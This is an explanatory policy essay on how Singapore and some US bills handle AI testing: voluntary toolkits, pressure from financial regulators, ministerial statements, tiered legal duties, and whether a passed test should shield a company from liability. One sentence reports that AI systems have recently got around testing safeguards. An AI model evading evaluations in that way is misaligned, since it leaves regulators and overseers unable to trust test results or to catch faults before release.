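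The MONITOR Act would give developers a reason to supply evidence, because they couldn't sell a model without approval. But a rule on releases doesn't by itself cover a model that the developer only uses internally. The draft SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside the company, where they could examine such models more easily, though they might come to depend on the company's goodwill. Most of the draft's measures also wouldn't start for 18 months. The FRONTIER Act's regulator could evaluate models, but without binding standards it would have less to judge them against.

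None of this is likely to happen quickly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. One of them would require outside audits of advanced AI developers.

The White House is using voluntary commitments to get some of the same results. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. The government's powers over a company that breaks a voluntary commitment are much less clear than its powers would be under a statute.

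### How voluntary testing becomes expected practice

Customers, insurers and courts can make a voluntary test hard to avoid. If Singapore's hospitals bought only chatbots that an accredited firm had tested, a supplier would have to pay for a test or lose those sales. An insurer could charge more to cover an untested agent. After an accident, a court could ask why a company skipped a free test that its competitors ran.

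Financial regulators can exert similar pressure. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told Parliament in July that guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later policies. One of its examples was the draft AI guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, which issued the final version on 7 October.

Under these guidelines, Singapore's central bank expects every financial institution to have clear responsibility for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life and deal with risks from other companies' AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Institutions can tailor their approach to their own level of risk. The guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027. Breaking them isn't an offence, but the central bank can take it into account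 when it assesses an institution. A bank that rents a chatbot now has a good reason to ask the supplier for test results, although Parliament has passed no general law on AI testing.

This kind of pressure works only on companies that depend on someone who cares about the result. The appliance shop's customers will probably never ask for a test report. Buyers may also choose a bad measure. If insurers started asking for a Moonshot grade, companies would aim for an A, which on some tests seems to require a score of only about 80%.

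### What Singapore proposed in September and October 2026

Singapore's ministers spoke more about binding rules in the autumn of 2026, but they did not propose a domestic law requiring AI testing.

| Date | Statement | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Teo says AI will need set-ups similar to civil aviation's "in time to come" | Any particular law, regulator or date |
| 21–26 September | Singapore joins an international call for control of frontier models, and its foreign minister suggests exploring a UN convention | The text of a treaty, and any duty on companies in Singapore |
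| 2 October | Teo says the bigger an AI action's potential impact, the stronger the safeguards and human oversight should be | Whether any of these safeguards would be compulsory |
| 6–7 October | Teo says Singapore is still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, and Tan Kiat How says the government is reviewing its frameworks for agents | Which uses, which safeguards and when |
| 28 October | Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposes an international pilot for reporting AI incidents | A permanent system |

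In her post on aviation, Teo noted that hundreds if not thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that she described the safeguards for advanced AI as "still taking shape". She cited AI Verify, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the country's governance frameworks as current efforts.

If Singapore applied the aviation comparison fully, it would make testing compulsory. An aviation authority certifies each type of aircraft and can ground it, but Teo did not propose an equivalent for AI. The comparison is also imperfect because a manufacturer can't redesign a certified aircraft without approval, whereas the shop's supplier can replace the model behind the chatbot overnight.

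Singapore takes a firmer position internationally. It joined *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which notes that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes that text as a call for binding international oversight by governments instead of corporate self-regulation. The article's headline goes a little further than the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, who asked countries to "explore all options", including a convention. He also called for rigorous testing before deployment.

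Singapore can consistently support binding oversight of frontier models abroad and voluntary testing of applications at home. The risks are different, and Singapore alone would struggle to control a model developed in another country. Chee (2026), in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*, reports Teo's view that testing provides the evidence for deciding which limits to set on AI systems. On this view, voluntary testing can be a step towards rules.

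Singapore's government says that existing rules already cover many of the risks. The journalist Elysia Tan (2026) reports in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that regulators work with operators of critical infrastructure to decide which safeguards they need, "whether voluntary or not". Employers who use AI will also have to comply with the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act.

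MPs have asked when the government would go further. In May, one asked what would lead it to turn its voluntary framework for agents into enforceable standards. MDDI (2026) replied that the uses of agents and the right safeguards were still evolving, but named no trigger. In July, the ministry said that the need for regulation depends on how people use the technology, what harm it could do and whether existing measures work. It said the government would act where both those measures fell short and it could design a suitable response. When another MP asked about mandatory requirements in August, MDDI (2026) referred him to the July answer.

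That answer gives sensible factors but no threshold, so a company can't tell how close its product is to regulation. It also depends on evidence that Singapore mostly hasn't collected. To judge whether existing measures work, the ministry would need to know how many serious faults voluntary testing finds and how many of them companies fix. But IMDA didn't ask to see the results of the tests in its pilot. On 4 November, the government was still working on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

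Wong's proposal would help fill part of this gap. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he wants countries and companies to share lessons from serious incidents more systematically. But incident reports only cover failures that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many failures testing prevented.

### Combining a legal duty with a toolkit

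A law can make testing compulsory and leave the method to a toolkit. It could require any company whose chatbot reads customers' records to test for leaks before launch, keep the results and show them to a regulator on request. The toolkit would explain how many prompts to send, how to plant canaries and how to measure the judge's errors. The regulator could update the toolkit every six months without going back to Parliament. In China, similarly, a national standard supplies the tests for the country's compulsory security assessment.

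This gives a lot of power to whoever writes the toolkit, and AI developers such as Microsoft and Google help guide the AI Verify Foundation. If its toolkit had legal force, the regulator should approve each version itself and publish its reasons.

Another design is a legal presumption of compliance, like the one in the EU AI Act for companies that follow an official European standard. A company may use another method but must then show that it works. This design gives small firms certainty and leaves room for better tests. The drawback is that everybody waits for the standard. The Council of the EU (2026) cited the late standards in the text that amended the Act. Legislators could reduce the delay by starting with duties that don't need a technical standard, such as keeping logs and reporting incidents.

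Legislators can also make the duty depend on the risk:

- The appliance shop would run its own tests and keep a record.
- A hospital with a triage chatbot would need an independent test against thresholds set by the health regulator.
- A frontier developer would need a full audit, with access to internal models and a regulator able to stop a release.

A company shouldn't be able to choose its own category, as New York's employers in effect could. A law could instead base the category on a list of what a system can do. The shop's chatbot would then need stricter testing once it could pay refunds without a manager's approval, whatever the shop thought of the risk.

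This tiered design addresses the worry about small firms better than a uniform audit requirement would, and prevents frontier developers from opting out. It would also let the government tighten the rules for one use at a time as tests improve.

### When a pass becomes a legal shield

All these designs raise the question of how much legal protection a pass should give. Suppose a hospital's triage chatbot gives dangerous advice when patients write in Malay, but passes because the toolkit contains only English prompts. The hospital then learns of the fault from complaints. A repair would cost $100,000, and without one the hospital can expect to pay $300,000 in compensation, so the repair would save it money. If a pass were a complete defence, the hospital could expect to pay no compensation and would save money by leaving the fault alone.

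Accepting a pass as a complete defence would also give it more weight as evidence than Singapore's own authorities do, since they don't claim that a pass guarantees safety.

Courts have long been wary of this defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a tug company lost barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Few other tug owners supplied radios, but an American appeals court held the company liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a company that had run the usual tests could still be liable for ignoring an obvious danger.

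Refusing all protection may discourage some companies from testing, because a test creates a record of the faults it finds, and an injured customer's lawyer may use that record against the company. A law could narrow the protection instead. A pass would count in the company's favour only for the version and the risks that the test covered, and would not count if the company had hidden a bad result or already knew about the fault.

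Another possible compromise is based on the confidential reports that American pilots make. A regulator could waive its own fine for a company that promptly reports a serious fault and repairs it by a deadline. Patients and customers would keep the right to sue.
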